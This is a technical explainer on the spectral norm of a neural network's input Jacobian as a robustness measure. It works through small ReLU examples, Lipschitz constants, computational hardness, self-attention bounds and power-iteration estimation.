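# The Spectral Norm of a Network's Input Jacobian as an Indicator of Robustness

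## What the input Jacobian of a network is

The spectral norm of a neural network's input Jacobian is the largest rate at which the network's outputs can change as its input begins to change. Researchers use it chiefly for image classifiers, programs that take the pixel values of a picture and return a score for each possible label. A trained classifier may label a photograph correctly but give a different label to an altered copy that looks identical to a human viewer. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) describe such alterations as too small to see on a display or, for audio systems, to hear through a loudspeaker. The altered input is usually called an adversarial example, and the alteration a perturbation.

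Proving that no small perturbation changes a given answer takes a great deal of computation for networks of practical size. Computing the Jacobian norm takes much less, because it needs only the network's derivatives at the input in question. A small norm means that very small changes to the input have small effects on the scores, and many researchers take this as a sign that the network is hard to fool. They often report the norm as the network's "Lipschitz constant", which is properly the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two points of some region. *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024) estimates the constant by the largest singular value of the Jacobian. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) includes an experiment on "Lipschitz constant verification" that consists of computing the Jacobian's spectral norm at test points.

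### Logits and the size of a perturbation

A classifier with $d$ inputs and $k$ labels is a function $f$ that takes a list of $d$ numbers, $x$, and returns $k$ raw scores, called logits. The predicted label is the one with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a typical classifier has 150,528 inputs (224 × 224 pixels in three colours) and 1,000 logits. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, it has 3,072 inputs and ten logits.

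A perturbation $\delta$ is also a list of $d$ numbers, which the attacker adds to $x$. Two norms are common measures of its size. The Euclidean norm is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The maximum norm is the largest entry, ignoring signs. The perturbation (0.3, −0.4) has Euclidean norm 0.5 and maximum norm 0.4.

In high dimensions, a perturbation with a small maximum norm can have a much larger Euclidean norm. Tests on CIFAR-10 commonly limit the maximum norm to 8/255, so each pixel value, scaled from 0 to 1, can change by up to eight of its 255 steps. If all 3,072 values change by that much, the Euclidean norm of the perturbation is about 1.74. Other tests on the same images limit the Euclidean norm to 0.5, which rules out changing every value by 8/255 but allows a single value to change by half its range. The spectral norm uses Euclidean length for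 both input and output changes, so it does not correspond directly to tests that use the maximum norm.

### The Jacobian and its singular values

The input Jacobian $J$ at an input $x$ is a table of rates of change with one row for each logit and one column for each input. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the partial derivative of logit $i$ with respect to input $j$: how fast that logit changes when that input changes and the others stay fixed. For a small perturbation,

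$$f(x+\delta) - f(x) \approx J\delta .$$

The product $J\delta$ is a list of $k$ numbers, one for each row of $J$. Each number is the sum of that row's entries, each multiplied by the matching entry of $\delta$.

Take a classifier with two inputs and two logits whose Jacobian at some input is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A perturbation $(a, b)$ changes the first logit by $3a + b$ and the second by $a + b$. The squared length of the output change is $(3a+b)^2 + (a+b)^2 = 10a^2 + 8ab + 2b^2$. This depends on the direction of the perturbation as well as its length. Among perturbations of length 1, the largest value is $6 + 4\sqrt{2} \approx 11.657$ and the smallest is $6 - 4\sqrt{2} \approx 0.343$. Their square roots, 3.414 and 0.586, are the singular values of $J$.

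| Perturbation of length 1 | Change in the two logits | Length of the change |
|---|---|---|
| (0.924, 0.383), stretched most | (3.154, 1.307) | 3.414 |
| (1, 0), first input only | (3, 1) | 3.162 |
| (0, 1), second input only | (1, 1) | 1.414 |
| (0.383, −0.924), stretched least | (0.224, −0.541) | 0.586 |

The direction of greatest stretch raises both inputs, the first more than the second. The direction of least stretch is perpendicular to it and raises one input while lowering the other, and the two effects on the logits nearly cancel. $J$ turns the circle of unit perturbations into an ellipse whose half-axes have lengths equal to the singular values. Larger matrices do the same in more dimensions, and an ImageNet Jacobian has up to 1,000 non-zero singular values.

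The spectral norm of a matrix is its largest singular value, here 3.414. To first order, a perturbation of Euclidean length 0.1 can therefore change these logits by at most 0.341. The *pointwise Jacobian norm* is the spectral norm of the input Jacobian at a given input.

The Frobenius norm, which does not depend on direction, is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, here $\sqrt{9+1+1+1} = 3.464$. It also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values ($11.657 + 0.343 = 12$), so it is never smaller than the spectral norm. *Disentangling Latent Shifts of In-Context Learning with Weak Supervision* (2024) describes it as a common substitute for the spectral norm because it is easier to compute. In this example the two differ by less than 2 percent because one singular value dominates. With 1,000 equal singular values, the Frobenius norm would be almost 32 times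 the spectral norm.

The Frobenius norm of the Jacobian describes the network's average sensitivity to small random perturbations, while the spectral norm describes its sensitivity in the worst direction. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) shows that if one adds a little random noise of variance $\epsilon$ to each input coordinate, the expected squared change in the output is $\epsilon$ times the squared Frobenius norm.

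The root-mean-square stretch of a unit perturbation in a random direction is the Frobenius norm divided by $\sqrt{d}$. For an ImageNet classifier with $d = 150{,}528$ inputs and 1,000 logits, this is less than a twelfth of the spectral norm, whatever the entries of the Jacobian. The output of an image classifier can therefore change little under random noise and still change a lot under a carefully chosen perturbation of the same length.

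### The Jacobian of a ReLU network

A neural network computes its logits in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights, $W$, and adds a list of learned constants, $b$, called biases. Every layer except the last then applies a non-linear function to each number. The most common choice in the work on Jacobian norms is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each number in a hidden layer belongs to a unit, which is "on" if the ReLU keeps its value and "off" if the ReLU replaces it with zero.

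Here is a small network that has the Jacobian of the example above. It has three hidden units,

$$u_1 = \max(0, x_1), \quad u_2 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2), \quad u_3 = \max(0, x_2 - 1),$$

and two logits, $z_1 = 2u_1 + u_2$ and $z_2 = u_2 + 2u_3$. At the input (1, 0.5) the first two units are on and the third is off. The network there is simply $z_1 = 3x_1 + x_2$ and $z_2 = x_1 + x_2$, which gives the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 1). In matrix form,

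$$J = W_2 D W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix $D$ in the middle is a diagonal mask with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off, so units that are off contribute nothing to the Jacobian. The Jacobian of a deeper network is the product of its weight matrices, one per layer, with a mask between each neighbouring pair. The biases do not appear in the product, but they help determine which units are on.

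The weights are fixed after training, so the Jacobian differs between inputs only through the masks. As long as the input moves without switching any unit on or off, the masks and the Jacobian stay the same, and the approximation $f(x+\delta) - f(x) \approx J\delta$ is exact. The input space therefore splits into pieces, and on each piece the network is a linear function plus a constant. Novak and colleagues identify the piece that contains an input by recording a 0 or a 1 for every unit.

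In the small network, the third unit switches on when $x_2$ passes 1. If the first two units are also on, the Jacobian becomes the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), whose spectral norm is 4. At the input (1, 0.999) the pointwise Jacobian norm is 3.414, but increasing the second input by 0.002 raises it to 4. When all three units are off, as at (−1, −1), the Jacobian is zero and the logits do not respond to small changes.

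The derivative may not exist on the borders between pieces. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, prove that the product formula is still correct at almost every input, meaning that the set of exceptions has zero volume. They give an example of an exception using the network $\max(0, x) - \max(0, -x)$, which always returns $x$ and so has slope 1 everywhere. At $x = 0$, however, both units are off, so the formula gives 0.

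### Attacks, robust accuracy and weight decay

The usual way to test a classifier directly is to attack it. Attacks need the loss, a number that training tries to make small and that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is a standard attack that changes the input to increase the loss. In the version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, each step is

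$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L\right)\right).$$

The attacker computes the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the input, moves each input value by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and then applies $\Pi$, which brings the result back within the allowed distance of the original input. Repeating this many times, often from a random starting point, gives a much stronger attack than the older fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step.

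Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation, including no perturbation at all. With an allowed distance of zero, it equals ordinary accuracy. Nobody can try every perturbation, so researchers usually report accuracy under a particular attack, which can only overestimate robust accuracy because the attack may miss a perturbation that works. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on perturbed pictures, a method known as adversarial training, and then tested it against increasingly strong attacks with a maximum norm of 8/255. The network classified 87.3 percent of the unaltered test pictures correctly, 56.1 percent after a one-step attack, 50.0 percent after seven steps of PGD, and 45.8 percent after twenty steps.

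Results have improved considerably since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 networks published up to 2024, using a stronger set of four attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 network at the same distance has 93.6 percent ordinary accuracy and 75.28 percent accuracy under attack.

Weight decay is part of ordinary training and has no direct connection with attacks. At every training step, it multiplies all the weights by a number slightly below one, in addition to the change that reduces the loss. In one of the training runs in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026), this shrinks the weights by at most 0.048 percent per step. Weight decay was originally meant to stop a network from fitting accidental features of its training data. Apte argues that with today's very large training sets, the main benefits of weight decay are more stable training and a lower final loss.

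Weight decay matters for the Jacobian because the weight matrices are factors in the product above. The decay step shrinks every singular value of a weight matrix by the same proportion (Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov, 2026, *Spectral Weight Decay*). If nothing else changed, this would make the Jacobian smaller, but the rest of the training step can enlarge the weights again.

### Origins of the measurement

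Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and linked them to matrix norms in the same paper. They searched for the smallest perturbation that would make a network give a chosen wrong label. They made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label a series of ordinary pictures "ostrich" with a root-mean-square change of about 0.0065 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. On handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images hardly readable but left accuracy at 51 percent, while adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced it to zero.

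To explain this, Szegedy and colleagues looked at how much each layer can stretch a change in its input. For a ReLU layer, the spectral norm of the weight matrix is an upper limit, since the ReLU never increases a difference. Multiplying the limits of all the layers gives a limit for the whole network. For the two-layer network above, the weight matrices have spectral norms of 1.732 and 2.449, so the limit is 4.243, slightly more than the true maximum of 4. For AlexNet they list limits between 2.75 and 11 for eight layers, which multiply to roughly 793,000. They note that small limits guarantee that small perturbations have small effects, but large limits do not prove that adversarial examples exist.

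Novak and colleagues measured the Jacobian itself at data points to learn why some networks generalise better than others, that is, lose less accuracy when moving from training pictures to new ones. They trained thousands of networks with different sizes and training methods on four image collections, and for most comparisons kept only those that classified essentially every training picture correctly. Networks with a smaller average Jacobian norm at test points tended to generalise better. Training on random labels raised the norm, and enlarging the training set with shifted copies of the pictures lowered it.

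Unlike the pointwise Jacobian norm, the quantity in that study was a Frobenius norm, and it came from the Jacobian of the probabilities after the softmax. Novak and colleagues also tried the logit Jacobian and found it less predictive of test performance. In the small example, the logits at the input (1, 0.5) are 3.5 and 1.5, and the Frobenius norm is about 0.30 for the probability Jacobian and 3.464 for the logit Jacobian. Increasing the second input raises both logits equally, so the probabilities do not change. The probabilities also barely change when one logit is much larger than the rest, even if its label is wrong. Some misclassified test pictures in the study had Jacobian norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones, although the pictures with the highest norms were mostly misclassified.

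Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, later studied the Lipschitz constant using the spectral norm at data points, recording both the maximum and the mean over a sample. They warn that the mean can be far below the maximum and is not enough on its own to support a claim about the Lipschitz constant.

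## Sensitivity at a point, in a region and everywhere

### Three quantities with one name

The pointwise Jacobian norm belongs to a single input. A Lipschitz constant belongs to a set of inputs, and its value depends on the set. For a region $R$ of the input space it is

$$L(f;R) = \sup_{x,y \in R,\; x \neq y} \frac{\|f(x)-f(y)\|_2}{\|x-y\|_2},$$

where the supremum, "sup", is the smallest number that none of the ratios exceeds. If $R$ is a ball of stated radius around an input, the result is a local Lipschitz constant. If $R$ is the whole input space, it is the global Lipschitz constant, $L(f)$.

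The small ReLU network with three hidden units shows how far the three can differ.

| Input | Pointwise norm | Constant, ball of radius 0.4 | Constant, ball of radius 1.5 | Global constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 3.414 | 3.414 | 4 | 4 |
| (1, 0.999) | 3.414 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 3.414 | 4 |

Even a small ball around (1, 0.999) contains inputs where the third unit is on. At (−1, −1) all units are off, and the nearest inputs with different logits are a distance of 1 away.

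Papers use the name "local Lipschitz constant" for different entries of this table. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, define it over a region, as above. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, define it as the norm of the derivative at one input, and Khromov and Singh use the term the same way. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, start from balls of radius $\varepsilon$ but write their results for a single input, leaving out the supremum to simplify the notation. A "local Lipschitz constant" given without a region or radius is usually a pointwise norm.

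### From the Jacobian to the constant

The two kinds of quantity have an exact connection. A region is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points, as a ball does. For a differentiable function on an open convex region,

$$L(f;R) = \sup_{x \in R} \|J(x)\|_2 .$$

To see that no pair of points can have a larger ratio, move from $x$ to $y$ along the segment and add up the changes in the output:

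$$f(y) - f(x) = \int_0^1 J\big(x + t(y-x)\big)\,(y-x)\,dt .$$

At every point on the segment from $x$ to $y$, the Jacobian stretches $y-x$ by at most its spectral norm, so the output changes by at most the supremum of that norm times $\|y-x\|_2$. Conversely, there are inputs whose pointwise norm is as close to the supremum as desired. For a very short step from such an input, in the direction the Jacobian stretches most, the ratio of output change to step length almost equals that norm.

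The argument fails if the segment leaves the region. For example, suppose a flat ring with inner radius 1 and outer radius 2 is cut along one radius, and let $f$ be the angle around the centre, measured from one side of the cut. The gradient of $f$ has length at most 1 everywhere in the ring. But two points on opposite sides of the cut can have values almost $2\pi$ apart however close together they are, so $f$ has no finite Lipschitz constant. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, state the equality for convex domains. Castin and colleagues state it for every open connected region. The cut ring is a counterexample to that statement, but they derive their bounds on balls, which are convex.

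ReLU networks need one more step, because they have no derivative on the borders between their linear pieces. The usual replacement is Clarke's generalised Jacobian, after the mathematician Frank Clarke. It is a set of matrices: all the limits of Jacobians at differentiable inputs that approach the border point, together with all weighted averages of those limits. At the input (1, 1) of the small network, the third unit is about to switch on. Clarke's set there contains the matrices

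$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 + 2t \end{pmatrix}, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1,$$

with spectral norms from 3.414 to 4. An average of matrices never has a larger norm than the largest among them, so the maximum always comes from one of the adjoining pieces. Jordan and Dimakis use this to prove the equality for functions that are not differentiable everywhere and have several outputs, with the supremum running over Clarke's set. The borders therefore never raise the constant above what the pieces already give.

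Software can still compute the wrong slope exactly on a border. PyTorch, for example, takes the slope of the ReLU at zero to be 0. With this convention, the product formula gives $\max(0,x) - \max(0,-x)$ a slope of 0 at $x = 0$, although this function equals $x$ everywhere. Jordan and Dimakis give an example with the opposite error, $2x - \max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)$, which also equals $x$ everywhere but has a computed slope of 2 at $x = 0$. A computed norm could therefore exceed the true Lipschitz constant. They prove that this is impossible for all ReLU networks except a set with zero volume in the space of possible weights and biases.

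### Lower bounds and an upper bound

In practice researchers have a finite sample of inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$. They want to know about a data region $D$, which contains the kind of input that the network will meet, or about the whole input space. For a network of linear layers and ReLUs, the quantities stand in a fixed order:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\|J(x_i)\|_2 \;\le\; \max_i \|J(x_i)\|_2 \;\le\; \sup_{x\in D}\|J(x)\|_2 \;\le\; L(f) \;\le\; \prod_{\ell}\|W_\ell\|_2 .$$

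Khromov and Singh call the middle term the effective Lipschitz constant. Every term to the left of $L(f)$ is a lower bound on it, so $L(f)$ can be large even when the sampled maximum is small. The layer-product bound on the far right is the only upper bound in the chain.

For the small network, we use the sample (1, 0.5), (1, −1.5) and (−1, −1), and the data region is the square in which both inputs lie between −2 and 2. The Jacobian's spectral norms at the three points are 3.414, 2 and 0. The values in the chain are 1.805, 3.414, 4, 4 and 4.243.

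The local Lipschitz constant for a ball around $x_i$ is at least $\|J(x_i)\|_2$ and at most the global constant $L(f)$, but it can be smaller or larger than the maximum of $\|J(x_j)\|_2$ over the sample.

One could also estimate the constant directly from its definition, by computing the ratio for every pair of sample points. Khromov and Singh tried this on a network with one hidden layer of 256 units, trained on MNIST1D, a small data set of 40-number inputs in ten classes. After 50,000 passes through the training data, the largest ratio between two training points was 8.84 and the largest Jacobian norm was 19.39. Both are lower bounds, so the larger one is the better estimate. The Jacobian norm also takes less computation for large samples, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size.

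The layer-product bound is loose because it assumes the worst case in every layer at once. Each weight matrix stretches one input direction most and maps it to a particular output direction. The product of the spectral norms is exact only if each ReLU mask turns the most-stretched output direction of one layer into the most-stretched input direction of the next. In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Scaman and Virmaux (2018) calculated that if one singular value dominates in each layer and these directions are random and independent, even the best possible mask keeps only about $1/\pi$ of the stretch. A network with five linear layers has four such masks, so the product is too large by a factor of about $\pi^4$, or roughly 100. Real layers are not independent and often have several large singular values, so Scaman and Virmaux treat this factor as the most that a correction could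 tighten the bound.

### The exact constant is hard to compute

A ReLU network with $m$ hidden units has up to $2^m$ masks, and its Lipschitz constant is the largest Jacobian norm over the masks that some input produces. Scaman and Virmaux proved that deciding whether the constant is below a given number is NP-hard, even for two-layer networks, so no fast method is known that works for every such network. Their proof reduces a known hard problem, minimising a concave quadratic function over the corners of a cube, to the two-layer case.

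Approximation is also hard in the worst case. Jordan and Dimakis proved, for two other choices of norm, that no fast algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network's description. Their proof assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) notes that for three layers, approximation within any constant factor is already NP-hard. It also shows that exact computation for two layers stays hard in a strong sense when the number of inputs is small. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026) settles a remaining Euclidean case, two-layer networks whose output weights are all positive. Such networks compute convex functions, which are usually easier to optimise.

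Exact methods exist for small networks. Jordan and Dimakis wrote the problem as a mixed-integer program, in which some variables can only be 0 or 1 and represent whether each unit is off or on. *ExLipBaB* (2026) extends an earlier exact algorithm to a wider class of piecewise linear networks, and stopping it early still gives guaranteed upper and lower bounds.

Exact Lipschitz constants can be used to check faster estimates. One of the tests by Jordan and Dimakis used networks with three hidden layers of 20 units that tell handwritten ones from sevens. For a region of inputs within 0.1 of a centre in the maximum norm, the exact method took 69 seconds on average. The largest gradient norm over a random selection of points took a third of a second to compute and was 42 percent too low. The layer product, with a conversion factor for the norm, was 213 percent too high. On networks trained on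 artificial data, the sampled maximum was 33 percent too low and the layer product was almost eleven times the true value. The true constant was therefore between 1.5 and 1.7 times the sampled maximum in these tests. This error is moderate, but it makes a network look less sensitive than it is.

### How close the sampled maximum comes

The main argument that the sampled maximum is a good stand-in for the effective constant in trained networks comes from Khromov and Singh. They started with a problem with two-dimensional inputs, where they could search the input space almost completely. They drew 15 points from each of three overlapping clusters and trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units until it classified all 45 correctly. The largest Jacobian norm was 135.8 at the training points and 144.2 on a grid of one million points covering the square from −5 to 5. Extending the square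 to ±10 did not change the grid maximum. The layer product was 389.1.

The sampled maximum was only 6 percent below the grid value. Khromov and Singh explain this by noting that the network is steepest along the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. Some training points lie close to that boundary because the clusters overlap. The explanation is plausible for larger problems too, since adversarial examples show that the boundary passes close to ordinary pictures. But 45 points cover a square far better than a million pictures cover a space of 150,528 dimensions, where checking the result with a grid is impossible.

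For larger networks they looked for higher norms at inputs outside the training set. On MNIST1D they added the test points and a million mixtures of pairs of data points, and the maximum stayed much nearer to the training-set value than to the layer product. For a ResNet50, a 50-layer convolutional network, trained on ImageNet, the layer product exceeded the sampled maximum by about 40 orders of magnitude, and the layer product was already around $10^{27}$ before training. With a gap this large, the true maximum could be closer to the sampled maximum than to the layer product and still be many orders of magnitude above the sampled maximum.

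Khromov and Singh ran a more demanding check on a ResNet18, a smaller network of the same family. They took the 1,000 ImageNet training images with the highest Jacobian norms, averaged them in pairs, and measured the norm at each average. The whole distribution of norms moved upwards, but by less than a factor of 2.

They also attacked the training images of six CIFAR-10 networks of different widths, using a form of PGD with 1,000 steps and a maximum Euclidean distance of 0.5. They compared the largest norm over the original images with the largest norm over the attacked ones.

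| Channels in first layer | Maximum, original pictures | Maximum, attacked pictures | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 148.29 | 139.54 | −5.9% |
| 7 | 633.68 | 658.03 | +3.8% |
| 10 | 756.37 | 739.00 | −2.3% |
| 20 | 172.15 | 173.07 | +0.5% |
| 30 | 123.61 | 129.13 | +4.5% |
| 40 | 106.35 | 102.14 | −4.0% |

Adding random noise to MNIST1D inputs also left the maximum nearly unchanged. These results support using the sampled maximum to compare networks or to track one network over time. They do not establish the supremum, because none of the searches optimized for a high norm. PGD optimizes for a high loss, which can occur where the norm is low.

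### A stable maximum says little about a single picture

The table compares two maxima over a whole data set, and these may come from different pictures. Their closeness therefore doesn't show that the norm hardly changes around each picture. In the network with 7 channels, the norm could rise from 20 at a picture to 600 within 0.5 of it without changing the maximum.

The rows where the maximum falls show that the norms of individual pictures change. In the narrowest network, the maximum fell from 148.29 to 139.54, so the norm of the picture with the original maximum must have fallen by at least 8.75. The table gives only this minimum change, and only for that picture.

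In the small network, the sampled maximum is a good estimate of the global constant, even though the pointwise norm at one input is a useless estimate of the sensitivity around it. With (1, 0.5) and (−1, −1) as the data set, the sampled maximum is 3.414, which is 15 percent below the global constant. The norm at (−1, −1) is 0, but the constant for the ball of radius 1.5 around that point is 3.414.

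The averages of ImageNet pictures have the same limitation. They show that the norm midway between two high-norm pictures is not extreme, but that midpoint is much farther from either picture than an adversarial perturbation reaches. The comparison also gives no information about low-norm pictures.

In residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, Khromov and Singh found that most images had low norms and a few had very high ones. They infer that such networks must be smooth near most samples. But they measured the norms only at the samples, so an image with a low norm could still have a steep region close by. Settling this requires a separate search around each image, or a bound that holds over the whole ball around it.

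Before training, a network's sensitivity at a single point can approximate its sensitivity over the whole input space. Dirksen and colleagues studied wide ReLU networks with random weights, no biases and one output. With high probability, the gradient norm at any fixed input matches the global Lipschitz constant up to a fixed factor and a term that grows as the square root of the logarithm of the depth. This result does not carry over to trained networks, where the norms vary strongly from image to image.

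### Self-attention

The chain of inequalities has no finite upper end for transformers, the architecture of most language models and many recent image classifiers. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into patches and represents each as a list of numbers called a token. Its main operation, self-attention, replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens. The weights are a softmax of the dot products between tokens.

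Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this operation has no finite global Lipschitz constant. In the simplest case each token is a single number and the output for token $i$ is

$$f_i = \sum_j P_{ij}\,x_j, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{e^{a x_i x_j}}{\sum_k e^{a x_i x_k}},$$

with a learned number $a$ that is not zero. If $x_i = 0$, all the dot products are zero and every one of the $N$ tokens gets the weight $1/N$. The derivative of $f_i$ with respect to $x_i$ at that point is

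$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_i} = a\,\mathrm{Var}(x_1,\dots,x_N) + \frac{1}{N},$$

where Var is the variance of the tokens. Take $a = 1$ and the three tokens 0, $t$ and $-t$. The variance is $2t^2/3$, so the derivative is 1 for $t = 1$, 67 for $t = 10$ and 6,667 for $t = 100$. A tiny change in the middle token moves the weight from one distant token to the other, and the output moves with it. The other tokens can be arbitrarily far apart, so the derivative has no upper limit.

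The trouble comes from the tokens entering twice, once in the dot products and once in the average, rather than from the softmax. *Softmax is $1/2$-Lipschitz* (2025) shows that the softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2 in all the usual norms, and its measurements on the attention scores of three ViTs stayed below that value. Luo and colleagues also find 1/2 for the Euclidean norm and correct earlier papers that used 1.

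An infinite factor makes the layer product infinite, so Khromov and Singh report only sampled norms for their ViTs. Their ImageNet norms come from 50,000 images and a single training run. A ViT's sensitivity to real images is still finite, because pixel values are bounded and, as Kim and colleagues point out, attention has a finite constant on any bounded set of inputs. That constant depends on the size of the set. They also propose a variant of attention that replaces dot products with distances between tokens. It has a finite global constant if the network uses the same weights to compute queries and keys.

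Normalisation layers limit the inputs of ordinary attention too. They rescale each token before or after the attention step, keeping its length below a value set by learned weights. For tokens within such a limit, Castin and colleagues bound the Lipschitz constant of attention by a multiple of $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. They also measured pointwise norms of the attention layers in two language models, BERT and GPT-2. On ordinary text the norm grew roughly as $n^{1/4}$, so four times as many tokens raised it by about 40 percent. This understates the worst case, since on inputs constructed to be as bad as possible the norm grew as $\sqrt{n}$ and the same increase in tokens doubled it.

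Yudin and colleagues give a bound that also depends on the attention weights at the given input. It is small when each token puts nearly all its weight on one other token, because the softmax then barely responds to small changes. It reaches its maximum, 1/2, when the weight is split evenly between two tokens. In a large ViT on ImageNet pictures, their estimate of the softmax's Jacobian norm was off by 3.5 percent on average, compared with 85 percent for an earlier formula. The bound holds at the input where the weights are computed. By continuity it also extends to some neighbourhood of that input, but continuity alone does not determine how large.

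## Computing the norm on test samples

Automatic differentiation, the part of a deep-learning library that calculates gradients, gives access to the Jacobian $J$ through two operations. A backward pass takes a vector $u$ of weights, one for each logit, and returns the vector-Jacobian product $J^\top u$, which is the gradient of the weighted sum of logits with respect to the input. A forward-mode pass takes a direction $v$ in input space and returns the Jacobian-vector product $Jv$, which is the rate at which each logit changes as the input moves in that direction. Numerical analysts study matrices like this, which can be multiplied by a vector without being written out. *Make the most of what you have* (2025) lists Jacobians among its examples.

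### The exact method

If $u$ is 1 for one logit and 0 for the others, the backward pass returns one row of $J$. Computing all of $J$ for a classifier with $k$ logits therefore takes $k$ backward passes, and a singular value decomposition of $J$ then gives its spectral norm. For the small ReLU network at (1, 0.5), two passes return the rows (3, 1) and (1, 1).

The decomposition can use the much smaller $k \times k$ matrix $JJ^\top$, whose largest eigenvalue is the square of the spectral norm. In the example, this matrix has rows (10, 4) and (4, 2), and its eigenvalues are the squared singular values, 11.657 and 0.343.

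A single backward pass can compute one row of the Jacobian for every image in a batch, provided that no image affects another image's logits. The pass differentiates the sum of one logit over the batch with respect to the input images.

On CIFAR-10 the exact method takes ten backward passes per image, which is practical for the whole test set. On ImageNet it takes 1,000 per image, and each Jacobian has about 150 million entries, or 600 megabytes at four bytes per entry. In the experiments in *Model-Aware Regularization For Learning Approaches To Inverse Problems* (2020), a convolutional network's Jacobians for ten samples filled 16 gigabytes of memory.

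Measuring the maximum over the ImageNet training set requires evaluating about 1.2 million Jacobians of size 1,000 by 150,528. Khromov and Singh estimate that doing this for one saved state of a network takes almost as much computation as a full training run, which for a ResNet50 is about 106,000 gradient evaluations on batches of 1,024 images. The Jacobians require about 1.2 billion backward passes on single images, compared with 108 million for training, although a Jacobian pass can skip the gradients of the weights. Khromov and Singh also replaced PyTorch's built-in norm function with a power method, described next, which was almost ten times faster in some cases.

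### Power iteration

Power iteration finds the largest singular value without building the matrix. At an input $x$ it runs as follows.

1. Run the network on $x$ and keep the intermediate values.
2. Draw a random direction $v$ with $d$ normally distributed entries and scale it to length 1.
3. Compute $p = Jv$. Its length is the current estimate of the norm. Set $u = p / \|p\|_2$.
4. Compute $q = J^\top u$. Its length is a better estimate. Set $v = q / \|q\|_2$.
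5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimate stops changing, or for a fixed number of rounds, and return the last length.

For a ReLU network, *Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks* (Johansson, Engsner and colleagues, 2022) computes $Jv$ by passing $v$ through the layers with all biases set to zero and each ReLU replaced by the on/off mask recorded at $x$. In the small network at (1, 0.5), the first weight matrix maps the direction (1, 0) to (1, 1, 0), the mask leaves it unchanged, and the second weight matrix maps it to (3, 1), the first column of $J$. The product $J^\top u$ is computed by passing $u$ through the same layers in reverse.

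Some libraries support only backward passes well. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) computes $Jv$ with two backward passes. The first gives $g = J^\top u$, and the second differentiates the dot product of $g$ and $v$ with respect to $u$. Since $g$ is linear in $u$, this derivative is exactly $Jv$.

Here is a run on the example matrix, with rows (3, 1) and (1, 1), starting from $v = (1, 0)$.

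| Product | Result | Length (estimate) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| $J(1, 0)$ | (3, 1) | 3.162 | 0.252 |
| $J^\top(0.949, 0.316)$ | (3.162, 1.265) | 3.406 | 0.0083 |
| $J(0.928, 0.371)$ | (3.157, 1.300) | 3.414 | 0.00025 |

The direction $v$ moves from (1, 0) to (0.928, 0.371), close to the direction of greatest stretch, (0.924, 0.383). A full round, which takes two products, multiplies the component of $v$ along the direction of greatest stretch by $\sigma_1^2$ and the component along the other singular direction by $\sigma_2^2$, where $\sigma_1 > \sigma_2$ are the singular values. The second component therefore shrinks relative to the first by a factor of $(\sigma_2/\sigma_1)^2$ per round. The error of the estimate depends on the square of the ratio between the components, so each product multiplies the error by $(\sigma_2/\sigma_1)^2$, here about 1/34, as the last column shows.

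If $\sigma_2$ is 99 percent of $\sigma_1$, the method takes hundreds of products to separate the two directions. This has little effect on the estimate, because the Jacobian stretches any mixture of them by at least 99 percent of the spectral norm. For an $n \times n$ matrix, roughly $\log n$ steps from a random start give the norm to within a constant factor, according to *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* (2026). The Lanczos method converges faster because it combines the results of all earlier products instead of using only the latest.

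### A truncated run underestimates the norm

Each estimate is the length of the output for some unit vector, so it cannot exceed the spectral norm. The estimates also never decrease from one product to the next, so stopping early gives a value that is too low.

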